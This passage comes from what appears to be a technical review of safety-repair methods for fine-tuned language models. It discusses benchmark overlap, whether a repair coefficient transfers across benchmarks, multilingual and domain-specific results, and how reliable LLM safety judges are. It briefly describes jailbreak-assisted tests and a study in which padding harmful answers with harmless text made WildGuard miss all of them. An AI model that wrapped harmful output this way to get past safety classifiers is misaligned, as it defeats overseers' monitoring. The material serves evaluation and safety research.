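| HarmfulQA | 18.2% | 5.9% | 68% | 74% |
| AdversarialQA | 29.7% | 10.3% | 65% | 69% |
| DangerousQA | 7.8% | 2.5% | 69% | 85% |

CATQA does not stand out in the fully fine-tuned models either. Averaging the individual models' results gives reductions of 79% on CATQA, 85% on HarmfulQA, 78% on AdversarialQA and 87% on DangerousQA.

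This is fairly good evidence that the vector works beyond the questions used to develop it. HarmfulQA is the cleanest test because Bhardwaj and colleagues describe its 98 topics as disjoint from CATQA's categories. They acknowledge that the other two sets may overlap with CATQA.

The overlap could still have inflated the CATQA result if CATQA is a harder benchmark and the repair would have done even worse without the overlap. For example, the English LoRA model answered about 183 of the 550 questions harmfully before the repair and about 74 afterwards. In the worst case, the 183 included all 100 questions used to build the vector, and the repair fixed all of those but only reduced the other harmful answers from 83 to 74, or by 11%.

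That extreme is unlikely, since the same model's compliance fell by 55% to 68% on the other three benchmarks. Separate results for the 450 questions not used to build the vector would have settled this.

The same γ can meet a fixed limit on harmful compliance on one benchmark and exceed it on another. In the table, harmful compliance at γ = 0.5 was 2.5% on DangerousQA and 13.2% on CATQA. A developer who wanted a rate below 5% would accept this γ based on DangerousQA but reject it based on CATQA, even though the percentage reductions were similar.

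### Overlap in Safety Arithmetic

In one test, Hazra and colleagues trained their harm vector on all of the roughly 388 questions in NicheHazardQA, then evaluated the repaired models on the same questions. The table gives the reduction in harmful compliance from the weight edit without activation steering.

| Model | NicheHazardQA (used for the vector) | HarmfulQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | DangerousQA |
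|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 70% | 63% | 35% | 41% | 29% |
| Mistral | 8% | 21% | 35% | 27% | 12% |
| WizardMath | 17% | 33% | 36% | 47% | 8% |
| LlamaMath | 65% | 63% | 65% | 35% | 56% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 33% | 44% | 33% | 12% | 42% |

Llama-2 improved most on the questions used to train the vector, as expected if overlap inflates the result. Its rate of harmful answers on them fell from 31.6% to 9.6%. But Mistral improved least on those questions, where its rate fell only from 41.1% to 37.8%. Based on the rates for each topic, Mistral gave about 161 harmful answers before the edit and 153 after it. On three of the six topics, it gave one or two more than before.

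Even Llama-2's result could instead be because the vector works better on questions like those in NicheHazardQA and HarmfulQA than on AdvBench's instructions. Llama-2's compliance fell almost as much on HarmfulQA, which wasn't used for the vector, as on NicheHazardQA. In a version of Llama-2 with one edited fact, compliance fell by 92% on NicheHazardQA, 94% on HarmfulQA and 51% on AdvBench.

Mistral's result doesn't rule out an effect from overlap either. The weight edit did little for Mistral on most benchmarks, so such an effect would be harder to see. Mistral may also have needed a larger γ.

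Training on a question doesn't guarantee a better answer to it. When the whole harm vector was subtracted from Llama-2, instead of only its largest entries, harmful compliance on NicheHazardQA rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.3%. A better test of the effect of overlap between training and test questions would train the vector on half of the questions and compare the repaired model's answers on the two halves.

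### Other languages

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their repair on a Chinese translation of CATQA as well as the Vietnamese one. The translations include the 100 questions behind the vector, so the language was new but the requests weren't all new. These are the averages for the LoRA models trained on Chinese and English Alpaca:

| Language of the questions | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Reduction | Share restored |
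|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 34.6% | 14.3% | 59% | 63% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 49% | 60% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% | 31% | 44% |

The repair restored nearly the same share of the lost safety in Vietnamese as in English, although it looks weaker in Vietnamese. Much of the remaining difference between the two languages existed before fine-tuning, when the aligned model complied with almost five times as many harmful questions in Vietnamese as in English. The repair was clearly less effective in Chinese.

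The result for Vietnamese is less favourable with full fine-tuning, where the repair restored 61% of the lost safety, compared with 79% in English for the same two models. The paper's Chinese results for the repaired, fully fine-tuned models are identical to its Vietnamese results for LoRA. This looks like a copying error, so the Chinese results can't be used as evidence.

A larger γ might help in Chinese, but only if the safety vector contains what the model needs to refuse Chinese requests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) argues that RESTA relies heavily on the coverage of its harmful data and can't target the neurons tied to particular languages. Testing a range of γ values on Chinese prompts would help show whether the problem is the coefficient or the vector. If compliance kept falling towards the aligned model's 15.3% as γ increased, 0.5 was too small.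 If it levelled off well above that, adding Chinese questions to the data used to build the vector would be more promising than raising γ.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that some transfer between languages also occurs with a different weight edit, one that strengthens a single safety direction. A direction found with English prompts made models refuse more harmful requests in Arabic, and vice versa. Transfer was weaker in Yi-6B-Chat, especially in Arabic, where the model refused relatively few harmful requests before the edit.

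### Other professional fields

General benchmarks can miss almost all of the safety lost in a specialised model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* demonstrates this with five models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The paper's repair method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the aligned model's activations and uses it to edit a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model:

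new W = W + α × r rᵀ × (the part of W most active on harmful prompts)

The edit pushes the model's activations along r, more strongly when the input resembles the harmful prompts. The coefficient α sets the edit's strength. SPECTRA adds no safety vector, so α is not a γ.

The researchers tested general safety on the first 100 AdvBench prompts and medicine on an existing test set. For law and finance, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate prompts, then filtered them by hand, keeping 201 for law and 142 for finance. The table shows harmful compliance before and after the repair.

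| Fine-tuned model | AdvBench | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.0% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The three Llama-2 models seem to need no repair when tested on AdvBench, but the medical model complied with more than a quarter of the harmful medical requests. A developer who chose the coefficient using AdvBench would have had no reason to set it above zero.

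SPECTRA reduced compliance with harmful prompts in the model's own field by 60% to 90% in four of the five cases. The exception was Llama-2 for finance, where compliance fell from 8.5% to 7.0%, a difference of about two answers out of 142. Scores on ordinary tests in the models' fields fell by about two points at most, so the models weren't refusing everything.

The field-specific prompts are also a cleaner test of the refusal direction than AdvBench, because the researchers found that direction using prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and two other sets. They don't mention removing the prompts they used from the AdvBench test.

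These results still don't show that one coefficient works across fields. The researchers chose α separately for each model through "mild hyperparameter tuning", with values from 0.01 to 0.1 for the attention weights. They don't name the data they used for tuning. If they looked at the field-specific results while tuning, those prompts were selection data too.

Refusals rose by at most 1.3 points on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, which were used to check for over-refusal. This is a weak test because few everyday instructions sound dangerous.

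Seth and colleagues found a similar gap in a model they had fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Fine-tuning lowered its refusal rate on general harmful requests from 91.5% to 87.5%, and a weight repair raised it to 93.5%, above the original level. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the repair raised it only to 4.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 24 prompts, of which the model would have refused two before fine-tuning and one after the repair, so there was little safety to restore. New safety training for its field, or a filter, would help such a model more than a larger coefficient.

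A separate medical test applied RESTA with γ = 0.3 to a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Each repair method had been calibrated separately. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.5% to 60.0% on HarmBench but fell from 81.5% to 76.5% on AdvBench. Accuracy on medical questions also dropped, from 50.6% to 46.5%. The changes in refusals are small enough that chance could explain them, but the HarmBench result alone would have suggested that this γ made the model slightly safer.

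### A frozen coefficient or a redrawn curve

The strictest test of a coefficient is to choose it on one benchmark, freeze it, and measure harmful compliance on another. Repeating the whole sweep on the second benchmark is less strict, because it allows a different γ to look best there. In this invented example, the developer wants harmful compliance to be at most 6%:

| γ | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
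|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 6% |
| 1 | 4% | 5% |

A developer who chose γ = 0.5 on benchmark A would get 20% compliance on benchmark B, even though both curves end at a low rate and a paper could reasonably report that the repair works on both. A plot of compliance against accuracy would not show this mismatch unless it labelled each point with its γ.

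No published study appears to have chosen a safety vector's γ on one set of harmful prompts and then tested the same value on a new benchmark. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept γ at 0.5 on every benchmark but don't say what data they used to choose it, and Farn and colleagues chose λ based on task performance. *REINS* (2026) uses separate prompts to choose its coefficient and to report results, but that coefficient controls activation steering rather than weight arithmetic.

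Hazra and colleagues kept 10% of the harm vector's entries across benchmarks and models, a setting they apparently chose using Llama-2 on DangerousQA. For Llama-2, it transferred well to other benchmarks, and the trimmed vector did better than the whole one on all five. It transferred less well to other models. For WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca, the whole vector left less harmful compliance than the trimmed one on three of the five benchmarks.

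*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) is the nearest case to a frozen coefficient. Its method finds the attention heads and neurons most involved in detecting and refusing harmful requests, then multiplies their output weights by fixed factors rather than adding a safety vector. Chu, Sun and Weng tried a range of factors on AdvBench requests combined with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that make a model more likely to comply.

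The size of the scaling factors mattered a lot. With one type of jailbreak, scaling the selected attention heads in Llama-2 by a factor of two produced safe answers to 85% of requests, but scaling them by a factor of four produced safe answers to only 6%.

Chu and colleagues then tested the same factors on MaliciousInstruct, a different set of harmful requests. The table shows harmful compliance under another jailbreak method, before and after they doubled only the heads that detect harmful requests.

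| Model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 86% → 63% | 37% → 19% |
| Llama-2 | 90% → 21% | 11% → 1% |
| Mistral | 91% → 74% | 64% → 55% |
| Guanaco | 90% → 83% | 66% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 | 97% → 96% | 53% → 46% |
| Qwen3 | 92% → 50% | 38% → 18% |

The average rate fell by 29% on AdvBench and 33% on MaliciousInstruct, so the fixed factor worked about as well on the new requests. The comparison required jailbreaks because, without them, five of the six models already gave safe answers to at least 99% of the MaliciousInstruct requests before the edit.

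This is encouraging but only indirect evidence about γ. The edit strengthens parts that a model already has, and Chu and colleagues didn't test it on models that had lost safety through task fine-tuning. They also don't explain how they chose the final factors.

Bhardwaj and colleagues already had the data to test the coefficient γ directly. They could have chosen it on HarmfulQA, kept it fixed, and reported harmful compliance on the 450 CATQA questions they hadn't used to build the vector.

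## Scoring the same answers with a second judge

A harmful-compliance rate depends on the judge as well as the model. If two judges disagree about which answers are harmful, the same sweep can produce different curves and different choices of γ. Anyone who has saved the answers from a sweep can check this fairly easily by running another judge on them.

### The judges behind the published curves

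Bhardwaj and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, and Hazra and colleagues apparently did too. Farn and colleagues used WildGuard, which they describe as comparable to GPT-4. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. Zhou and colleagues apparently also used Llama Guard 3.

Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude the answers that GPT-4 declines to label from their rates, which could distort the results if GPT-4 declines mostly on the worst ones. For example, if a fine-tuned model gives 20 harmful answers in 100 and GPT-4 declines to label 5 of them, the measured rate is 15 out of 95, or 15.8%. If the repaired model gives 4 harmful answers in 100 and GPT-4 declines to label one of them, the measured rate is 3 out of 99, or 3.0%. The true rate fell by 16 points, but the measured rate fell by only 12.8. Farn and colleagues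 exclude verdicts that their software can't read, but they report that the number was negligible.

Zhou and colleagues call their safety scores refusal rates, but Llama Guard labels answers as safe or unsafe, and a safe answer need not be a refusal. A model asked how to pick a lock might explain in general terms how locks work, or write something irrelevant. Neither is a refusal, but a safety classifier could reasonably label both safe. Before any repair, Zhou and colleagues' Llama-3.1 model for news classification scored 4% on AdvBench and 49% on HarmfulQA. Harmless answers to HarmfulQA questions may account for some of that gap. WildGuard avoids this confusion by labeling refusal and harm separately.

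### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. The measured rate includes the harmful answers that the judge catches and the safe answers that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

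true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and harmful compliance appears to fall from 28% to 8% after a repair. The corrected rates are

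(0.28 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 27.1%

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 3.5%

The repair removed 87% of the harmful answers, not the 71% that the raw figures imply. The correction is larger at the low rate because nearly all the answers there are safe, so there are more that the judge can wrongly label as harmful. Even a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured harmful-answer rate of about 5% with this judge. A developer who required a lower rate might therefore reject every coefficient.

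If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same throughout a sweep, its errors shift the curve and shrink every difference between two settings to 85% of its true size. The settings keep their order, and the same ones stay on the frontier.

The correction needs human labels, which add uncertainty. With 100 safe and 100 harmful answers labelled to estimate the judge's error rates, the corrected 3.5% has a standard error of about 2.9 points on 400 test prompts, compared with 1.4 points for the raw 8%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so at low rates it is better to label more safe answers. Labelling 180 safe and 20 harmful answers reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between safe and harmful answers.

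### Errors that change with the coefficient

A larger γ can change how a model writes, which may change how often the judge is wrong. In the invented sweep below, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers at every γ. In the last column, its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92 at γ = 0.75 and to 0.85 at γ = 1, because it labels some garbled answers harmful.

| γ | True harmful compliance | Measured, constant errors | Measured, changing errors |
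|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 4% | 8.4% | 18.0% |

The curve still falls all the way to γ = 1 if the judge's error rates are the same at every γ, but if they change with γ, it turns upwards after γ = 0.75, which then looks safest. Correcting every point with the specificity measured at γ = 0 does not fix this, because it only lowers the measured rate at γ = 1 from 18.0% to 15.3%, when the true rate is 4%.

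A repair can also look better than it is if the judge's error rates change with γ. Suppose the true rate is 10% at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 1, but at γ = 1 the model opens its harmful answers with a warning, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.60. The measured rate then falls from 13.5% to 10.5%, although the model is no safer.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of this problem, though its judges labelled answers correct or incorrect rather than harmful or safe. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

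The correction failed because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

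Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model being compared. In a sweep, this means labelling some answers by hand at each coefficient that matters, such as 0, the preferred γ and the largest γ. Even that may not be enough, because on maths questions the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a clear lead for the wrong model.

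The most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, PPI++, starts with the estimate from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find that 5% of 100 random answers at one γ are harmful. The judge flags 9% of those answers and 8% of all 400, so the sample probably contained slightly more harmful answers than the full set would predict. PPI++ lowers the 5% by up to one point, depending on how well the judge's labels match the human ones. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, putting it at 14.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge.

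### Answer style and judge reliability

A change in writing style alone can alter a safety score. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite the answers as bullet points, as formal news or as a story, while keeping the meaning. When people labelled the rewritten answers, they gave at least 99% of them the same label as before, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the answers were.

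| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original / bullets / news / story | Safe answers flagged: original / story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 14% / 24% / 36% | 22% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% / 48% / 52% / 70% | 10% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% / 2% / 4% / 2% | 12% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 2% / 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate for harmful answers rose by 24 percentage points when the answers were turned into stories. Each percentage is based on only 50 answers, so WildGuard's 10-point rise represents five answers. The larger changes are harder to attribute to chance.

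Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after each answer. WildGuard then missed all 50 harmful answers, while Llama Guard missed 28% of them. The added text was a deliberate attack on the judge, and a repaired model wouldn't normally write that way. But a partially repaired model might surround a harmful answer with long warnings, and WildGuard could be a poor choice for detecting such answers.

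Judges are known to disagree on answers that mix caution with compliance. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly on answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety message.

One of the two researchers also read 50 answers on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. If all three were choosing between the same labels, the researcher could agree with at most one judge per answer, so the total could not exceed 50, yet it is 88. The judges may have disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal, while the researcher only checked whether it was safe. If so, the check is little evidence of which judge is better at recognising harm.

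Giving a judge more specific instructions may not help much. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges different definitions of safety and new information about the context. The judges could use new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with their built-in standard of safety. A hospital that wrote its own rules for medical answers would therefore need to check that the judge applied them.

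### SafeMERGE under ShieldGemma

Djuhera and colleagues did re-score their results with another judge, ShieldGemma-9B, a classifier based on Google's Gemma. They report harmful compliance under both judges for seven versions of each model, on two sets of harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama-2 and GSM8K, with Llama Guard's figure first and ShieldGemma's second:

| Model | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
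|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 5.0% / 4.5% | 2.0% / 1.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 27.8% / 27.3% | 16.4% / 16.0% |
| SafeInstruct | 7.5% / 7.3% | 6.2% / 5.9% |
| RESTA | 7.5% / 7.2% | 4.3% / 4.1% |
| Merging with the aligned model | 9.5% / 8.9% | 6.8% / 6.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 10.2% / 9.6% | 6.9% / 6.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 7.5% / 7.1% | 5.7% / 5.2% |

Llama Guard's and ShieldGemma's scores differ by at most 0.5 points on HEx-PHI and 0.6 points on DirectHarm. The methods rank in the same order under both judges, except that ShieldGemma separates three methods that tie on DirectHarm under Llama Guard.

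ShieldGemma's rate is lower in all 112 such pairs across the four models and two tasks, by 0.2 to 1.3 points and 0.5 on average. Changing the judge clearly reverses the order of only two pairs of models, both among the Qwen-2.5 results for PubMedQA on HEx-PHI. RESTA goes from 0.4 points worse than merging with the aligned model to 0.1 points better, and Safe LoRA goes from 0.1 points worse than the aligned model to 0.1 points better. Neither reversal affects the paper's main comparison, so its ranking of methods doesn't seem to depend on which of these two judges is used.

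The two judges' scores are surprisingly close, though. In the tests by Eiras and colleagues, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful answers and Llama Guard missed 4%. With those error rates, a model that scored 27.8% under Llama Guard should score about 18% under ShieldGemma, but it scored 27.3%. The gap should also grow as the rate of harmful answers rises, but it is about half a point whether the rate is 2% or 28%.

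The error rates may not carry over between sets of answers. *Know Thy Judge* measured them on answers from a jailbreak benchmark, whereas many safe answers in the SafeMERGE experiments were probably plain refusals, which are easier to classify. Correcting SafeMERGE's 8.8% for Llama-3.1 with Llama Guard's error rates from *Know Thy Judge* gives −3.8%, which is impossible, so Llama Guard must have made fewer false alarms in the SafeMERGE experiments. ShieldGemma's instructions or cut-off may also have differed. Correcting a published rate requires error rates measured on similar answers.

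Similar totals also don't mean that the judges flagged the same answers. If each judge flags 30 answers out of 400, those could be the same 30 or entirely different ones. Djuhera and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed on individual answers. They also re-scored only the final setting of each method, so the check doesn't show whether scoring with ShieldGemma would have led to a different threshold for SafeMERGE or a different γ for RESTA.

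### How independent are two classifiers?

Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful answers are missed by both. If they tend to misjudge the same answers, that share could be as high as 10%, and comparing their verdicts would then reveal none of the missed answers.

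Llama Guard and ShieldGemma come from different companies and use different base models, which makes their judgments more independent. But safety classifiers have similar purposes and may have learned from similar data. Eiras and colleagues suspect that several of the judges they tested had been trained on the test answers or very similar ones. The HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard all missed more harmful answers when they were written as stories, so using two of these judges together wouldn't reliably catch such answers.

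A different kind of judge is probably more informative than a second safety classifier. One could pair Llama Guard with a judge that labels whether the model did what the user asked, or with a person who reads a sample of answers.

### Incoherent answers

The merged model may stop writing sensible answers if γ is much too large, and judges don't treat nonsense consistently. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in fine-tuned models without added safety vectors.

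They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA configurations and saving the model after each of five passes over the data. They measured accuracy on tasks with definite answers, and they gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the answers were harmful and GPT-2 to measure the answers' perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder to predict.

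Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, train a model to answer with a single letter or with true or false. After this training, some models answered harmful questions the same way. Replying "C" to a request for instructions on a crime provides no instructions, but Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe. In Qwen-3-4B, measured harmfulness tended to rise with perplexity. The version with the best ARC accuracy, 86.9%, had a harmful rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was mistaking incapable models for unsafe ones.

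This could make a repair look better than it is. Safe LoRA lowered the harmful rate of the Llama-3.1-8B model trained on ARC from 6.5% to as little as 1.8%, but it also made answers more coherent. Part of that drop may therefore have occurred because Llama Guard had fewer strange answers to mislabel.

Using a different judge can reverse the apparent trend even when answers are mostly coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues re-scored the models trained on Alpaca with the SORRY-Bench evaluator, which labels whether an answer complies with the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, since a model can respond to a harmful request with safe information. The two measures agreed better in larger models. In Llama-3.2-1B they often moved in opposite directions, as harmfulness fell between the first and last passes and compliance rose overall.

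Overshooting γ could therefore raise or lower measured harmful compliance, depending on how the judge labels garbled text. Suppose that at γ = 1.5 a model gives 12 harmful answers, 80 garbled ones and 308 coherent, safe ones. Harmful compliance is 3% if the judge labels garbled text safe and 23% if it labels it harmful. Among the coherent answers, the rate is 3.8%. It is clearest to report garbled answers as a separate category.

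The same problem may have affected Zhou and colleagues' test of RESTA at γ = 1. The Llama-3.1 model for sorting questions by topic lost most of its accuracy there but still seemed to comply with most AdvBench requests. If the judge labelled many garbled answers unsafe, the model was broken rather than harmful.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity with safety scores. Perplexity is a useful warning sign but not a complete test, because a model that repeats one phrase endlessly can have very low perplexity. Very short or repetitive answers need a separate check.

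### Reading the answers that matter

Two judges can also help a developer decide which answers to read. Suppose both judges label the 400 answers at the chosen γ, and a person then reads some from each group:

| Judges' labels | Answers | Read by a person | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Judges disagree | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
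| Both safe | 350 | 50 | 1 | 7 |

The estimated total is 37 harmful answers, or about 9%. This includes seven that both judges probably got wrong, which reading only the disagreements would have missed. That estimate of seven is the least certain number in the table. The 95% Wilson interval for one harmful answer in 50 is 0.4% to 10.5%, or roughly 1 to 37 of the answers that both judges called safe. The overall rate could therefore be from about 8% to 17%, and the best way to narrow that range is to read more of those answers.
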